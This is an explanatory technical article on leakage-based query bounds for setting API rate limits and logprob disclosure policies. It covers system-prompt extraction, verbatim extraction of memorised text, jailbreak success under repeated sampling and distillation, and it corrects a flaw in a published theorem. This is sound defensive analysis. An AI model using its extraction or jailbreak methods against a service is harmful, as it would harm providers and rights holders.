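# Using leakage-based query bounds to set rate limits and token-probability policies for language model APIs

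## What an API reveals and why a provider would count it

A leakage-based query bound is an estimate of the fewest requests an attacker needs to learn a secret from a language model, based on how much each reply reveals. The secret might be a system prompt (the hidden instructions a developer places before the user's message), a passage the model memorised in training, or the model's numerical parameters. It might also be a capability, which a competitor can partly copy by training another model on the replies, a process called distillation.

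Companies usually sell access to a model through an application programming interface, or API. The customer's software sends a request, and the company's servers run the model and send back a reply. A query is one request and its reply. The model stays on the company's servers, so an ordinary customer learns about it only from replies, and a single reply rarely reveals much. But a customer can send thousands of requests in a few minutes. If a provider can quantify how much information each reply leaks, it can work out roughly how many replies would reveal too much.

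### From scores to a reply

Language models read and write in tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. To continue a text, the model computes a raw score for every token in that vocabulary. This score is the token's logit. A formula called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. If token *i* has logit $z_i$, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

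so that every probability is positive and they all add up to 1. The provider's software draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the slightly longer text. A reply of 300 tokens takes 300 rounds of this.

Most users see only the sampled tokens. Some APIs also return the logarithm of each token's probability, called its logprob, and often the logprobs of the few most likely alternatives (top-k logprobs, where k is the number of alternatives). In an example from OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023), a model had to classify the headline "Tennis Champion Showcases Hidden Talents in Symphony Orchestra Debut" as technology, politics, sports or art. The reply contained only the word "Art", but the logprobs showed that "Art" had a probability of 97.23% and "Sports" 1.39%.

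Someone without logprobs could still estimate those figures by sending the same request repeatedly and counting the answers. Estimating the 97% figure with a standard error of one percentage point would take about 270 repeats, and "Sports" would appear about once in 72 tries. One query with logprobs gives both figures. Logprobs also reveal the model's internal scores (logits), up to a constant that all the tokens share, which matters to anyone protecting the model's parameters. The two logprobs in the example are −0.028 and −4.278, and their difference, 4.25, is exactly the difference between the two logits, because the softmax denominator is the same for both and cancels. This holds as long as the provider has not rescaled or altered the scores first.

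The availability of logprobs varies by model. The 2023 guide allowed up to five alternatives per token, while *Class ResponseTextDoneEvent.Logprob*, a page of documentation for OpenAI's Java library, mentions the top 20. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user says that GPT-5 series models typically return an error stating that logprobs "are not supported with reasoning models", though the same user got some from GPT-5.1. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a developer on Google's forum reports that those two models return none, though the older Gemini 2.5 Flash does. These are users' reports, not company policy, and they fit a technical explanation as well as a security one.

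A provider can also show or hide the long reasoning that many recent models write out before they answer. OpenAI tells developers in its guide to reasoning models that reasoning tokens "are not visible via the API", although it charges for them as output and shows the customer how many there were. The format in OpenAI's *Create a model response* can include the text, optional logprobs for each token, and the reasoning in encrypted form, which a customer can pass back to the model but cannot read.

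The signal is everything a reply shows the user, and the target is the hidden information an attacker wants. The question is how much the signal reveals about the target.

### Bits, entropy and mutual information

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. If a target *T* can take several values, and the attacker gives value *t* the probability $p(t)$, the attacker's uncertainty is the entropy

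$$H(T) = -\sum_t p(t)\log_2 p(t)$$

A yes/no question has an entropy of 1 bit if the attacker thinks both answers are equally likely, and 0.47 bits if the attacker is 90% sure of the answer. A random four-digit code has 10,000 possible values, so its entropy is 13.3 bits.

Mutual information is the amount by which the signal *Z* reduces that uncertainty on average:

$$I(Z;T) = H(T) - H(T \mid Z)$$

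where $H(T \mid Z)$ is the entropy that remains once the attacker has seen the signal. This is what leakage means: mutual information between signal and target, in bits per query.

Suppose the target is whether a system prompt contains a certain rule, and the attacker starts at even odds. A reply that settles the matter leaks 1 bit, which is all there is to leak. Now suppose that the reply only hints, and that the hint is right 55% of the time, whichever way the truth lies. The attacker's remaining uncertainty is

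$$-0.55\log_2 0.55 - 0.45\log_2 0.45 \approx 0.993 \text{ bits}$$

and the leakage is about 0.007 bits.

A single reply reveals almost nothing. But if the errors are independent from one reply to the next, an attacker who sends 100 such queries and takes the majority answer will be right about 84% of the time. It would take at least 138 of these replies to supply a full bit (1 divided by 0.0072), and in practice more, since later replies partly repeat what earlier ones revealed. If the model instead makes the same mistake every time, repeating the query gains the attacker nothing.

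Leakage can only be measured with respect to a particular target, such as the system prompt or the training text. A long essay on the French Revolution contains thousands of bits in the ordinary sense but may leak none about the system prompt. If the model is reciting a copyrighted book, the same essay may leak a great deal about the model's training text.

### The proposal to count

Kaneko and Baldwin (2025) proposed this quantity as a common measure for attacks on language models in *Bits Leaked per Query*, presented at NeurIPS 2025. They objected that most papers on such attacks only plot the success rate against the number of calls to the model, which shows how one attack performed but not how fast the best possible attack could be. Providers were also deciding what to hide case by case. Kaneko and Baldwin wanted a measure that would turn both disclosure choices and rate limits into "measurable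 safety margins".

The paper acknowledges that its mathematics is related to earlier work on twenty-questions games. Twenty yes/no answers can distinguish at most 2^20, or 1,048,576, possibilities, however well the questions are chosen. Unlike a yes/no answer, a language model's reply can carry much more than one bit about the target, or a tiny fraction of one.

Kaneko began to wonder about the risk when DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, showed users its model's reasoning, according to *How many queries does it take to break an AI?* (2025), an account by MBZUAI, the Abu Dhabi university where both men work. The account also gives the most usable version of the proposal, which is that if a provider discloses *I* bits per query and allows *N* queries per hour, the attacker's best-case progress is "pinned by N·I".

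If each query leaks at most 0.0072 bits, as with the weak hint above, and the provider allows 100 queries an hour, an attacker can gain at most 0.72 bits an hour. At that rate, learning the four-digit code with certainty would take at least 18 hours. An attacker who tolerates some chance of failure could stop sooner, and Kaneko and Baldwin's theorem describes how the minimum number of queries depends on that tolerance. If a change such as returning logprobs doubled the leakage per query, the provider could keep the same hourly maximum by halving the number of queries allowed.

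The product is a valid upper limit on the information an attacker can gain, provided that *I* is the leakage of the most revealing query an attacker could send. An average over ordinary customers' traffic could understate that leakage, because attackers choose their questions to learn the secret and ordinary customers don't. Kaneko and Baldwin therefore define leakage in their theorem as the most that any input can produce. This maximum is hard to measure, and MBZUAI acknowledges that the study's leakage figures are approximations. It adds that response times and caching can leak information that an analysis of tokens misses, and that a service with a weak moderation filter isn't helped by attacks requiring many queries.

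### A rate limit is not a query budget

The *N* in that product is a number per hour, so the product is a rate, but whether the attacker obtains the secret depends on the total. A rate limit caps the number of queries or tokens per unit of time, commonly a minute or a day. A query budget caps the total number of queries against one target until the provider reviews the account, blocks it, or changes the target so that the count can start again.

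Suppose an attack needs 1,000 queries. A rate limit of 100 queries a day, with no budget, spreads the attack over ten days, which gives the provider time to react. A total budget of 500 queries, with no rate limit, bounds what the attacker can learn by stopping the attack halfway, though the attacker may use all 500 in the first minute, before anyone has noticed.

Providers built their existing rate limits mainly to manage capacity and billing, and their documentation from the second half of 2026 largely supports this. It also lists misuse as a reason for the limits, but not leakage.

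OpenAI's *Rate limits* gives three reasons for having them: protecting against abuse, giving all customers fair access, and controlling the load on its servers. Its example of abuse is someone flooding the API with requests to overload it. Google gives much the same reasons for its Gemini API limits, and separately limits spending to guard against unexpected charges. Anthropic's *Rate limits* opens with the aim "to mitigate misuse and manage capacity". The company also sets monthly spending caps and, as a precaution against fraud and abuse, starts new customers on lower limits. None of the three companies describes a limit based on how much a reply reveals, or one that counts queries against a particular secret.

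The limits are also far too generous for that purpose. Anthropic's lowest standard tier allows between 1,000 and 4,000 requests a minute, depending on the model, and its highest allows between 10,000 and 13,000. Even 1,000 a minute is 1.44 million a day. Kaneko and Baldwin's headline figure for an attacker who sees only the text of replies is about a thousand queries, and far fewer where the API shows more. On the lowest standard tier, an attacker could send those thousand queries in about a minute if the replies were short. An attacker who adapts each request to the last reply would take longer, but only because they have to wait for each reply. The spending cap on that tier is $500 a month, which a thousand queries would reach only if they cost 50 cents each.

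These limits also don't count total use over the long term. Anthropic's allowance refills continuously, by a method called a token bucket, and Google's daily quotas reset at midnight Pacific time. An attacker who stays under the limit can keep querying for months.

The limits also measure the wrong thing. OpenAI applies them at the organisation and project level, "not user level". If a shop builds a chatbot on OpenAI's API and a visitor tries to extract the chatbot's system prompt, OpenAI counts that visitor's queries as part of the shop's total. OpenAI advises developers to cap each of their own users by the day, week or month, and to consider a hard stop or a manual review for anyone who exceeds the cap. This is the closest thing to a query budget in any of these documents, but it resets each period and does not depend on what the user was trying to obtain.

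One limit did depend on whether the reply included logprobs. In *Get logprobs at output token level*, another thread on Google's forum, a developer using an older Gemini model got an error after three calls because the account had used up its daily quota of requests with logprobs. The error message doesn't include a reason for the cap, which could be the cost of serving logprobs or caution about what they reveal. Still, the cap shows that a provider can limit replies with logprobs, which reveal more, without also restricting plain text.

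### What a policy has to settle

To turn N·I into a working rule, a provider has to decide on the target, the leakage, the budget, and the signals the API returns.

The last of these affects the others. Returning logprobs or visible reasoning can increase leakage, and higher leakage means a smaller query budget for the same protection. A provider whose customers depend on logprobs might therefore keep them and accept a tight budget, while one whose customers send very many requests would do better to return only text. The budget also depends on how likely an attack can be to succeed before the provider considers the risk unacceptable, which the provider has to decide without a formula.

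A provider can't calculate leakage until it has specified the target, which is the information that could leak. The target also determines what the provider can do when the budget runs out. A developer can rewrite a system prompt in an afternoon and restart the count, but memorised text generally stays in the model until the provider retrains or replaces it.

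## Deciding what to protect and which calculation fits

The right calculation depends on what the attacker wants as well as which secret you are protecting. A competitor may only want to know whether a shop's system prompt contains a discount rule, and can infer this from hints across many replies. Someone who wants to publish the prompt needs one reply in which the model prints it. A query budget that stops the competitor may be stricter than necessary to stop the publisher, or far too loose.

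Attackers broadly aim to infer a hidden fact, make the model emit a given text, or imitate the model. An attacker inferring a fact can make partial progress, and the leakage bound limits how fast. An attempt to make the model emit a text either works or fails, and the attacker learns almost nothing from a failure, so the number that matters is the chance of success per query. Imitation is also gradual, but the attacker is collecting useful examples and may not care about any particular secret.

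| Target | What the attacker wants | Aim | Calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Its rules, or its exact wording | Inference, or emission of the whole text | Leakage per query, or success probability |
| Memorised text | The words themselves | Emission | Success probability |
| Refusals | One reply the model should have withheld | Emission | Success probability, over every reply that would do |
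| Parameters | Numerical values, to some precision | Inference | Leakage per query |
| Capabilities | Another model that performs nearly as well | Imitation | Quality of the copy against number of replies |

Some targets can belong in different rows depending on what the attacker wants. For example, memorised text counts as an inference target if the attacker only wants to know whether the model trained on a certain person's medical record.

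The choice of calculation can greatly change the estimate of how many queries an attacker needs. Suppose a secret has 2^20 equally likely values, or 20 bits. An attacker who can get a correct answer to one well-chosen yes/no question per query needs 20 queries. If the attacker can only wait for the model to output the whole secret, with a chance of one in 2^20 per query, the attack takes about a million queries on average. The two calculations are easy to confuse because both produce a figure of "20 bits". If both attacks are possible, the provider has to plan for the faster one.

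### When one success is enough

If each query succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then all *n* queries fail with probability $(1-p)^n$. The overall risk *R*, meaning the chance of at least one success, is therefore

$$R = 1-(1-p)^n, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n = \frac{\ln(1-R)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

| Overall risk | Queries at p = 0.0001 | Queries at p = 2^−20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 10,500 |
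| 10% | 1,050 | 110,000 |
| 50% | 6,900 | 727,000 |
| 63% | 10,000 | 1,050,000 |
| 99% | 46,000 | 4,830,000 |

The 63% row is the average number of queries an attacker needs, which is 1/*p*. People tend to quote this figure, but it makes a terrible budget because an attacker who sends that many queries has about a 63% chance of succeeding. For small risks, you can approximate the budget by multiplying the average by the risk you can tolerate, so a 1% risk allows about a hundredth of the average.

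It is easy to confuse the chance of at least one harmful reply with the expected number of harmful replies. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful reply. A footnote equates the chance of at least one harmful reply with the expected number, which is 1. The chance is about 63%.

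Independence is a safer assumption here than it was for the weak hints, where a model could repeat the same mistake. If the service draws each reply afresh, repeated attempts with one prompt are independent. A service that caches its replies, or always picks the most likely token, gives the attacker no new draws. An attacker can also change the prompt after each failure. Liu, Evans and Xiong (2026), in *Beyond Indistinguishability*, prove that this can't beat the formula as long as *p* is the highest success probability that any single query can reach, though finding that *p* is the hard part.

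For memorised text, one forward pass is enough to calculate the chance that a model will reproduce a passage from a single prompt. In *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024) feed the model a passage from its training data and multiply together the probabilities it gives to each correct next token. This requires no sampling. They checked the formula against 1,000 sampled replies for each of 250 passages, and the results agreed.

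Researchers had usually given the model the opening of a passage, let it choose the most likely token at every step (greedy decoding), and checked once for a match. This test misses many passages that the model can reproduce through sampling. In one of Hayes and colleagues' examples, greedy decoding failed because the correct token ranked second at a single position, but ordinary sampling reproduced the 50-token passage 16.2% of the time. Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, reproduced 1.3% of 10,000 emails from the Enron collection under greedy decoding and up to 9.04% given enough samples. For the larger Pythia 12B, the figures were 3.07% and 16.07%.

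At a 90% chance of success and 500,000 queries per passage, the smaller model reproduced 4.4% of the emails it had trained on and 0.3% of emails it had never seen, so very little of the reproduction was luck.

Hayes and colleagues also report that the extraction rate stays close to zero if users get fewer than ten queries, but this result counts a passage only if extraction is nearly certain. When they counted passages with a 10% chance of extraction, the rate exceeded the greedy rate after a handful of queries, so the low threshold is the relevant one for a provider. They suggest that a cap on *n* "could be enforced through rate limiting", though the formula requires a query budget.

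*PrivacyGuard* (2025), a framework for privacy audits, includes the measure, and *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies it to models that don't generate text strictly from left to right.

### Inextractability

Hayes and colleagues' main results apply to one sampling method, which draws each token from the 40 most likely using the model's own probabilities. Many APIs let customers change both truncation, which sets how many of the top tokens stay in the draw, and temperature, which sets how strongly the draw favours the most likely ones. Liu and colleagues wanted a bound that holds for any choice of these settings.

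They define a service as (*l*, *b*)-inextractable, with respect to a set of protected texts, if an attacker needs at least 2^*b* queries on average to make it emit any sequence of *l* tokens from the set. Since the average is 1/*p*, this amounts to a cap on the most exposed sequence:

$$b = -\log_2\left(\max_z p_z\right)$$

where $p_z$ is the highest chance of getting sequence *z* in one query.

At *b* = 20, the average is about a million queries, but the risk reaches 1% after about 10,500, as the table shows. The definition comes from cryptography, where this gap hardly matters because designers commonly aim for 128 bits, and even a hundredth of the average is then about 3 × 10^36 attempts. At 20 bits, a query budget set at the average would be about 100 times too large to keep the risk to 1%.

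Liu and colleagues give a conversion for other probabilities of success, but in their comparisons they use it to find how many queries give the attacker a 99% chance of succeeding, which is 4.6 times the average. They argue that a single number is simpler and clearer for governance. Their argument seems right for comparing models but wrong for setting a limit.

To estimate *b*, they look at the rank of each correct token in the model's list of candidates. If the correct token ranks *r*th, at least *r* − 1 others are as likely or likelier, so its probability can't exceed 1/*r*. An attacker could get close to that by cutting the list off at *r* and raising the temperature until the remaining tokens are almost equally likely. (The proof in the appendix lowers the temperature towards zero, which would do the opposite; the main text has it right.) Multiplying over the sequence gives

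$$p_z \le \prod_{t=1}^{l}\frac{1}{r_t}$$

If the correct token ranks first 30 times and second 20 times in a 50-token passage, the bound is 2^−20, so *b* is 20. This bound assumes settings tuned token by token, which no real attacker could do without already knowing the text. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and intend the bound as a worst case.

The bound is a worst case over settings but not over prompts. The definition covers any attacker, but the bound assumes the prompt is all the text that comes before the sequence in the original document. The evidence that no other prompt works better comes from tests such as one with 200 extractions from GPT-2, where an optimised prompt that required hundreds of times more queries barely beat a 50-token stretch of the original. That is decent evidence about GPT-2, but it can't rule out a better prompt for another model.

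The definition also counts only sequences that appear whole in one reply, so the choice of *l* matters. Suppose the 20 bits in the example are spread evenly over five ten-token pieces. Each piece has 4 bits and takes 16 tries on average. An attacker who can tell when a piece is right could assemble the passage in about 80 queries instead of about a million. For text that attackers can check piece by piece, a provider should set *l* to the length of the shortest fragment worth stealing.

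A third difficulty is that *b* depends entirely on the weakest sequence. If greedy decoding reproduces even one protected sequence, *b* is 0 for the whole set, however safe the rest are. This is why the paper's experiments mostly report the share of sequences whose individual values fall below a given threshold. An attacker who would accept any of *M* protected sequences may have an easier task, but Liu and colleagues prove that this lowers the guarantee by at most log₂ *M* bits. With 1,024 sequences at *b* = 20, the guarantee falls to 10 bits, and the risk could reach 1% after ten queries. That's very pessimistic, since it adds up the best chance for every sequence as if one prompt could achieve them all.

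### What the extraction tests found

Liu and colleagues tested open models of up to 8 billion parameters, not commercial APIs. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on the Enron emails and used Llama-3.1-8B to study pre-training text, including web pages and books. Extraction was easier from larger models and harder for longer sequences.

The best truncation cutoff for the attacker varied widely between passages, because it matched the rank of each passage's lowest-ranked correct token. With the cutoff fixed at 40, only about 1.5% of 50-token sequences from the web pages were extractable even at 100,000 queries, because any token ranked below 40th had no chance of appearing. A provider that fixes the cutoff can therefore put some passages out of reach of repeated sampling, but they become extractable again if customers can raise it. A low cutoff also makes the best-memorised passages easier to extract, because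 it removes wrong tokens that the model might otherwise have sampled.

At *b* = 32, 20% of book sequences were extractable from Llama-3.1-8B. Extracting one of these sequences takes up to 4.3 billion queries on average, and up to 43 million queries give a 1% chance of extraction. The share of extractable sequences fell to 0.4% for a version with instruction tuning and further training against verbatim copying, and to 0.03% when the API also limited the available token probabilities.

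Part of that last improvement comes from how the estimate works. For a token in the API's visible list, it uses 1/*r*, where *r* is the token's rank. For any other token, it uses the model's ordinary probability, which is never higher than 1/*r*. Shortening the list therefore lowers the estimated risk. Measuring how much of the drop is real would require testing attacks on a restricted service.

### Why hiding membership does not prevent extraction

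A provider's existing privacy protections may not cover extraction. The best known, differential privacy, is a way of training that limits how much any one record can change the model. Auditors often test for it with membership inference, attempting to tell whether the model trained on a given record. Liu and colleagues argue that a model can pass such tests and still emit protected text.

These protections limit how much the model improves on what an attacker could have guessed without it. Let $p_0$ be the chance of producing the text without the model, and $p_1$ the chance with it. Leaving out a small error term, differential privacy with strength $\lambda$ (lower is stricter) guarantees that

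$$p_1 \le \frac{e^{\lambda}}{e^{\lambda}-1+1/p_0}$$

At a strict $\lambda$ of 0.1, an attacker's advantage in telling whether a record was used is at most 5%. But if the text is so familiar that $p_0$ is one half, the guarantee still allows the model to emit it 52% of the time. A copyright holder would object to that output even if the passage was easy to guess.

The proof compares upper limits on the two risks, but a higher limit doesn't show that the risk itself is higher. Two examples still support the conclusion directly. If thousands of documents quote a famous speech, the model will recite it, but nobody can tell whether the model trained on one particular copy. Conversely, training might raise the probability of a random string from 10^−200 to 10^−100. Someone who could see the probabilities would notice the change at once, but in practice the model will never print the string.

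In the GPT-2 tests, differentially private training did reduce extraction. Making it stricter added little, especially for sequences of ten tokens.

### Forecasting replies too rare to see in testing

With refusals, countless wordings of a forbidden answer would satisfy the attacker, so a provider can't just multiply out the probability of a single correct text. The obvious approach is to sample replies and have a judge, usually another model, count the bad ones, but ruling out rare failures this way takes many samples. If 1,000 test replies are all clean, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval), and at that rate a provider that accepts a 1% risk could allow only three queries. To allow 1,000 queries at the same risk, it would need about 300,000 clean replies.

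Angell and colleagues get around this by making the bad replies common. They alter the model's internal activations so that it misbehaves more often, sample from the altered model, and weight each harmful reply by how likely the original model was to write it:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p_{\text{original}}(x_i)}{p_{\text{altered}}(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

where $h(x_i)$ is 1 if the judge calls reply $x_i$ harmful and 0 otherwise. With 500 samples they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. The method needs the model's weights, which a provider has and an outside auditor usually doesn't. They checked it against 10,000 ordinary samples per request, so the much smaller probabilities they also report are largely unverified.

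The same paper shows how little one test reveals. Given 313 harmful requests with no attempt at trickery, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% harmfully in a single greedy reply. With 10,000 sampled replies per request, it answered 74% of the requests harmfully at least once. Wording mattered as much as repetition. Rephrasing one request to Microsoft's Phi-4 raised the probability of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%. A budget based on the original wording would have allowed more than 10,000 queries, but even one query is too many with the new wording.

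Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict these bad wordings before anyone sends them. Each query *i* has its own probability $p_i$, so the chance of at least one bad reply becomes

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

and a few dangerous queries can account for most of it. They measure $p_i$ over a small test set, take the ten highest values, and extend the trend to larger volumes. The trend is close to a straight line if one plots $-\log(-\log p)$ against the logarithm of the number of queries. Forecasting the worst of 90,000 queries from 900, they came within a factor of ten of the truth in 86% of misuse cases. Their forecasts of the overall chance were off by a factor of about 20 on average, even with 1,000 test queries. A provider that sets a budget this way would want at least that much margin. And the method assumes that future queries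 resemble the test set, while Jones and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers adapt.

Targets differ as well as wordings. In Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, the question is what share of 159 harmful requests an attacker will get answered after 1,000 attempts at each, judging from 100. Applying the simple formula to each request's observed success rate missed by 12.04 percentage points on average, nearly always too low. A request that failed 100 times gets an estimated probability of zero, and the formula then keeps it at zero forever. Feng and colleagues instead fit a distribution to the success rates of all the requests together. If $U_n$ is the share still unanswered after *n* attempts, then for larger *N*

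$$U_N \approx U_n\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

where $\alpha$ comes from the fit. If 40% are unanswered after 100 attempts and $\alpha$ is 0.4, about 16% will be after 1,000. This brought the average error down to 1.66 points. The fitted $\alpha$ applies only to one combination of attack, model and judge, so a provider would have to redo the fit when any of them changed.

Averaging over targets can hide one that is much more likely to leak. For example, if one of 1,000 protected passages has a 1% chance of appearing per query and each of the others has a one-in-a-million chance, a budget based on the average would allow about 900 queries for a 1% risk. But an attacker who goes after the exposed passage has a 1% chance of getting it on the first query and is almost certain to have it after 900.

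### Why imitation has no moment of success

These query bounds don't work for protecting capabilities. When someone trains a model on another model's replies, no single reply contains the capability they want to copy. Every good answer helps a little, including those the provider is glad to sell. Setting *p* to the chance that a query "succeeds" is meaningless, because nearly every query does.

The leakage calculation doesn't fit well either. A copy can be useful without matching the original's parameters, or even its exact answers. It may only need to write decent code in one language. The number of replies needed depends on what the copier's model could already do, which the provider can't see, and on how well the copier chooses the questions. One customer might build a competitor from 50,000 replies, while another gets almost nothing from the same number.

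A provider can run the experiment itself by training trial copies on, say, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 of its own replies and measuring how much of the gap to the original each copy closes. Suppose the original scores 80% on a coding test and the copy scores 40% before training. If 10,000 replies bring the copy to 60% and 100,000 bring it to 72%, they close half and four-fifths of the gap. The provider still has to decide which score is too close to the original, which is a commercial judgement. It also has to repeat the experiment as better starting models become available, because a stronger starting model may reach the same score with fewer replies.

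## From leakage per query to a minimum number of queries

An attacker who wants to infer a hidden fact learns a little from each reply, so there ought to be a minimum number of replies that could be enough. Kaneko and Baldwin claim to have found it. Let ε be the error tolerance, the probability of failure that the attacker accepts, and let $I_{\max}$ be the most that any one query can leak, in bits. Their main theorem states that the attacker must send at least

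$$N \ge \frac{\log_2(1/\varepsilon)}{I_{\max}}$$

queries. For an attacker who wants to be right 99% of the time, ε is 0.01 and the numerator is 6.64. If each query leaks at most 0.01 bits, the minimum would be 664 queries.

This formula does not give a valid minimum number of queries. One line of the proof doesn't follow from the line before it, and the formula fails in simple cases that can be checked by hand. For a yes/no secret, it overstates how many queries an attack needs, so a provider relying on it could set its limit too high. Most of the proof is sound, though, and leads to a weaker bound that a provider can use.

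Information-based query bounds predate this theorem. *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks* (2021) uses the entropy of a classifier's decision boundaries to give a lower bound on the number of queries needed to attack it almost as well as someone with full access could. Kaneko and Baldwin started from results that relate a guesser's error to the information in a single observation, and wanted to extend them to a series of queries, each chosen based on the earlier replies.

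### The proof, step by step

The target *T* has a fixed value that the attacker doesn't know. Each reply depends on the query, *T*, and randomness inside the model. After *N* replies, the attacker guesses *T*, and the guess is wrong with probability *P*.

The proof begins with Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory that links the chance of a wrong guess to the uncertainty that remains. Suppose the target is a yes/no question. Once the attacker has made a guess, the only thing left to find out is whether it is right. That is itself a yes/no question, and its entropy is

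$$h(P) = -P\log_2 P-(1-P)\log_2(1-P)$$

which Duchi (2013), in *Distance-based and continuum Fano inequalities with applications to statistical estimation*, calls the binary entropy function. An attacker who is right 99% of the time therefore has at most *h*(0.01), or 0.081 bits, of uncertainty left. If the target has *K* possible values, a wrong guess leaves up to *K* − 1 others, so the remaining uncertainty can be larger:

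$$H(T\mid Z_1,\dots,Z_N) \le h(P)+P\log_2(K-1)$$

The replies must have supplied the difference between this and the uncertainty at the start, *H*(*T*).

The proof then applies the chain rule, by which the information in a series of replies is the sum of what each reply adds to the ones before it. If no reply adds more than $I_{\max}$, then *N* replies supply at most $N I_{\max}$ bits. Putting the two steps together, an attacker who fails with probability at most ε needs

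$$N \ge \frac{H(T)-h(\varepsilon)-\varepsilon\log_2(K-1)}{I_{\max}}$$

as long as ε is lower than the failure rate of a blind guess. This is a correct and useful bound, provided that $I_{\max}$ really does limit what every reply can add. (The paper's definition doesn't guarantee this, for a reason that comes up below.)

Kaneko and Baldwin then observe that the entropy left after a good guess, the part with the minus signs, is less than $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$. From this they conclude that $N I_{\max}$ must be at least $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$, and dividing by $I_{\max}$ gives their theorem.

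### The step that fails

The remaining entropy has a minus sign in front of it, so replacing it with something larger makes the bound weaker. For an evenly balanced yes/no target at ε = 0.01, the substitution gives

$$N I_{\max} > 1-\log_2(100) = 1-6.64 = -5.64$$

which is true of any attack at all, including one with no queries.

Keeping the entropy as it was gives the bound that the argument actually supports:

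$$N \ge \frac{1-h(\varepsilon)}{I_{\max}}$$

At ε = 0.01 the numerator is 0.919. It approaches 1 as ε shrinks but never exceeds it, because a yes/no secret contains only one bit. The published numerator is 6.64 at the same ε, about seven times as large, and it grows without limit as ε shrinks.

A bad proof can still have a true conclusion, so the formula deserves a test of its own. Three easy cases are enough.

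If a reply settles the question, it leaks the full 1 bit, and one query is enough with no chance of error. The published minimum, however, is seven queries at ε = 0.01 (6.64 before rounding up) and twenty at ε = 0.000001.

An attacker who accepts a 50% chance of failure needs no queries and can just toss a coin. But the published minimum is $1/I_{\max}$, which is 138 queries for the weak hint described earlier (right 55% of the time).

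The theorem is also stated for any starting belief the attacker might have, but its minimum is too high for some of them. An attacker who is already 90% sure of the answer and accepts a 10% chance of failure can guess without making any queries, yet the published minimum is $3.3/I_{\max}$. In the corrected formula, the starting entropy and the remaining entropy cancel, so the minimum is zero.

### A weak hint, worked through

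Most replies from a language model are far from a clean yes or no, so the weak hint is a better test than these extreme cases. The hint here is a feature of the reply, such as a particular phrase, that appears 55% of the time if the hidden rule exists and 45% of the time if it doesn't. The attacker again starts at even odds, the replies are independent given whether the rule exists, and ε is 0.01.

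The hint leaks 0.00723 bits per query. Dividing 6.64 bits by this leakage gives a published minimum of about 920 queries, while dividing 0.919 bits by it gives the lower bound from Fano's inequality, about 127 queries.

The attacker's best method is Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test. After each reply, the attacker calculates how much more likely that reply was under one answer than under the other, and adds the logarithm of that ratio to a running total. Here, each reply with the feature adds $\log_2(0.55/0.45)$, or 0.29, and each reply without it subtracts the same amount. The attacker stops when the evidence favours one answer by 99 to 1, which means the total has reached $\log_2 99$, or 6.63, in either direction.

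On average the total moves 0.029 per reply towards the truth. Wald's approximation for the average length of the test is

$$\frac{(1-2\varepsilon)\log_2\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}}{0.029} = \frac{6.50}{0.029} \approx 224$$

where the factor 1 − 2ε allows for the occasional test that ends at the wrong answer. In practice the attacker would just count, and stop when one kind of reply was ahead by 23. That takes 225 replies on average and gives the wrong answer 0.98% of the time.

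The figure of 224 is an average, and some runs take much longer. Kaneko and Baldwin define their minimum as a number of queries fixed in advance, so a fair comparison also requires a fixed number. Even then, an attacker needs fewer queries than the supposed minimum of 920. The majority answer from about 540 replies will be right 99% of the time, and the majority from 919 replies would be right about 99.9% of the time.

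The same comparison for stronger hints, all at ε = 0.01:

| How often the hint is right | Leakage per query (bits) | Published minimum | Fano's floor | Sequential test, average | Majority vote, fixed number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.0072 | 920 | 127 | 225 | about 540 |
| 75% | 0.19 | 35 | 4.9 | 9.9 | 19 |
| 90% | 0.53 | 12.5 | 1.7 | 3.7 | 5 |
| 100% | 1 | 6.6 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |

In every row, both methods need fewer queries than the published minimum, but neither needs fewer than Fano's lower bound. That bound is quite loose, though. After 127 of the weakest hints, a majority vote would still be wrong about 13% of the time. A provider that uses Fano's bound is cautious by a factor of about two against an attacker who can stop early, and about four against one who can't.

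### Why the test is four times faster than the "minimum"

Kaneko and Baldwin use the same sequential test to argue that their bound is tight, meaning that an attacker can come close to it. In the example, however, the test needs only a quarter of the queries that the published bound requires. The gap comes from confusing two measures of how much a reply reveals.

The speed of the test depends on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how different two probability distributions are. If $p_1$ and $p_0$ are the probabilities of each possible reply when the answer is yes and when it is no, the divergence is

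$$D(p_1\|p_0) = \sum_z p_1(z)\log_2\frac{p_1(z)}{p_0(z)}$$

This is the average amount one reply adds to the running total when the answer is yes. In the example it is 0.029 bits.

The paper states that, for an evenly balanced target, the mutual information is half the sum of the two divergences, $D(p_1\|p_0)$ and $D(p_0\|p_1)$. That would make it 0.029 bits here as well, since the two are equal. But the mutual information is 0.0072 bits. The correct identity compares each distribution with the average of the two, $m = (p_1+p_0)/2$:

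$$I(Z;T) = \tfrac12 D(p_1\|m)+\tfrac12 D(p_0\|m)$$

In the example, *m* is 50%. The mutual information therefore compares 55% with 50%, a gap of five points, while the test compares 55% with 45%, a gap of ten. For small gaps, the divergence grows with the square of the gap, so doubling the gap quadruples the divergence.

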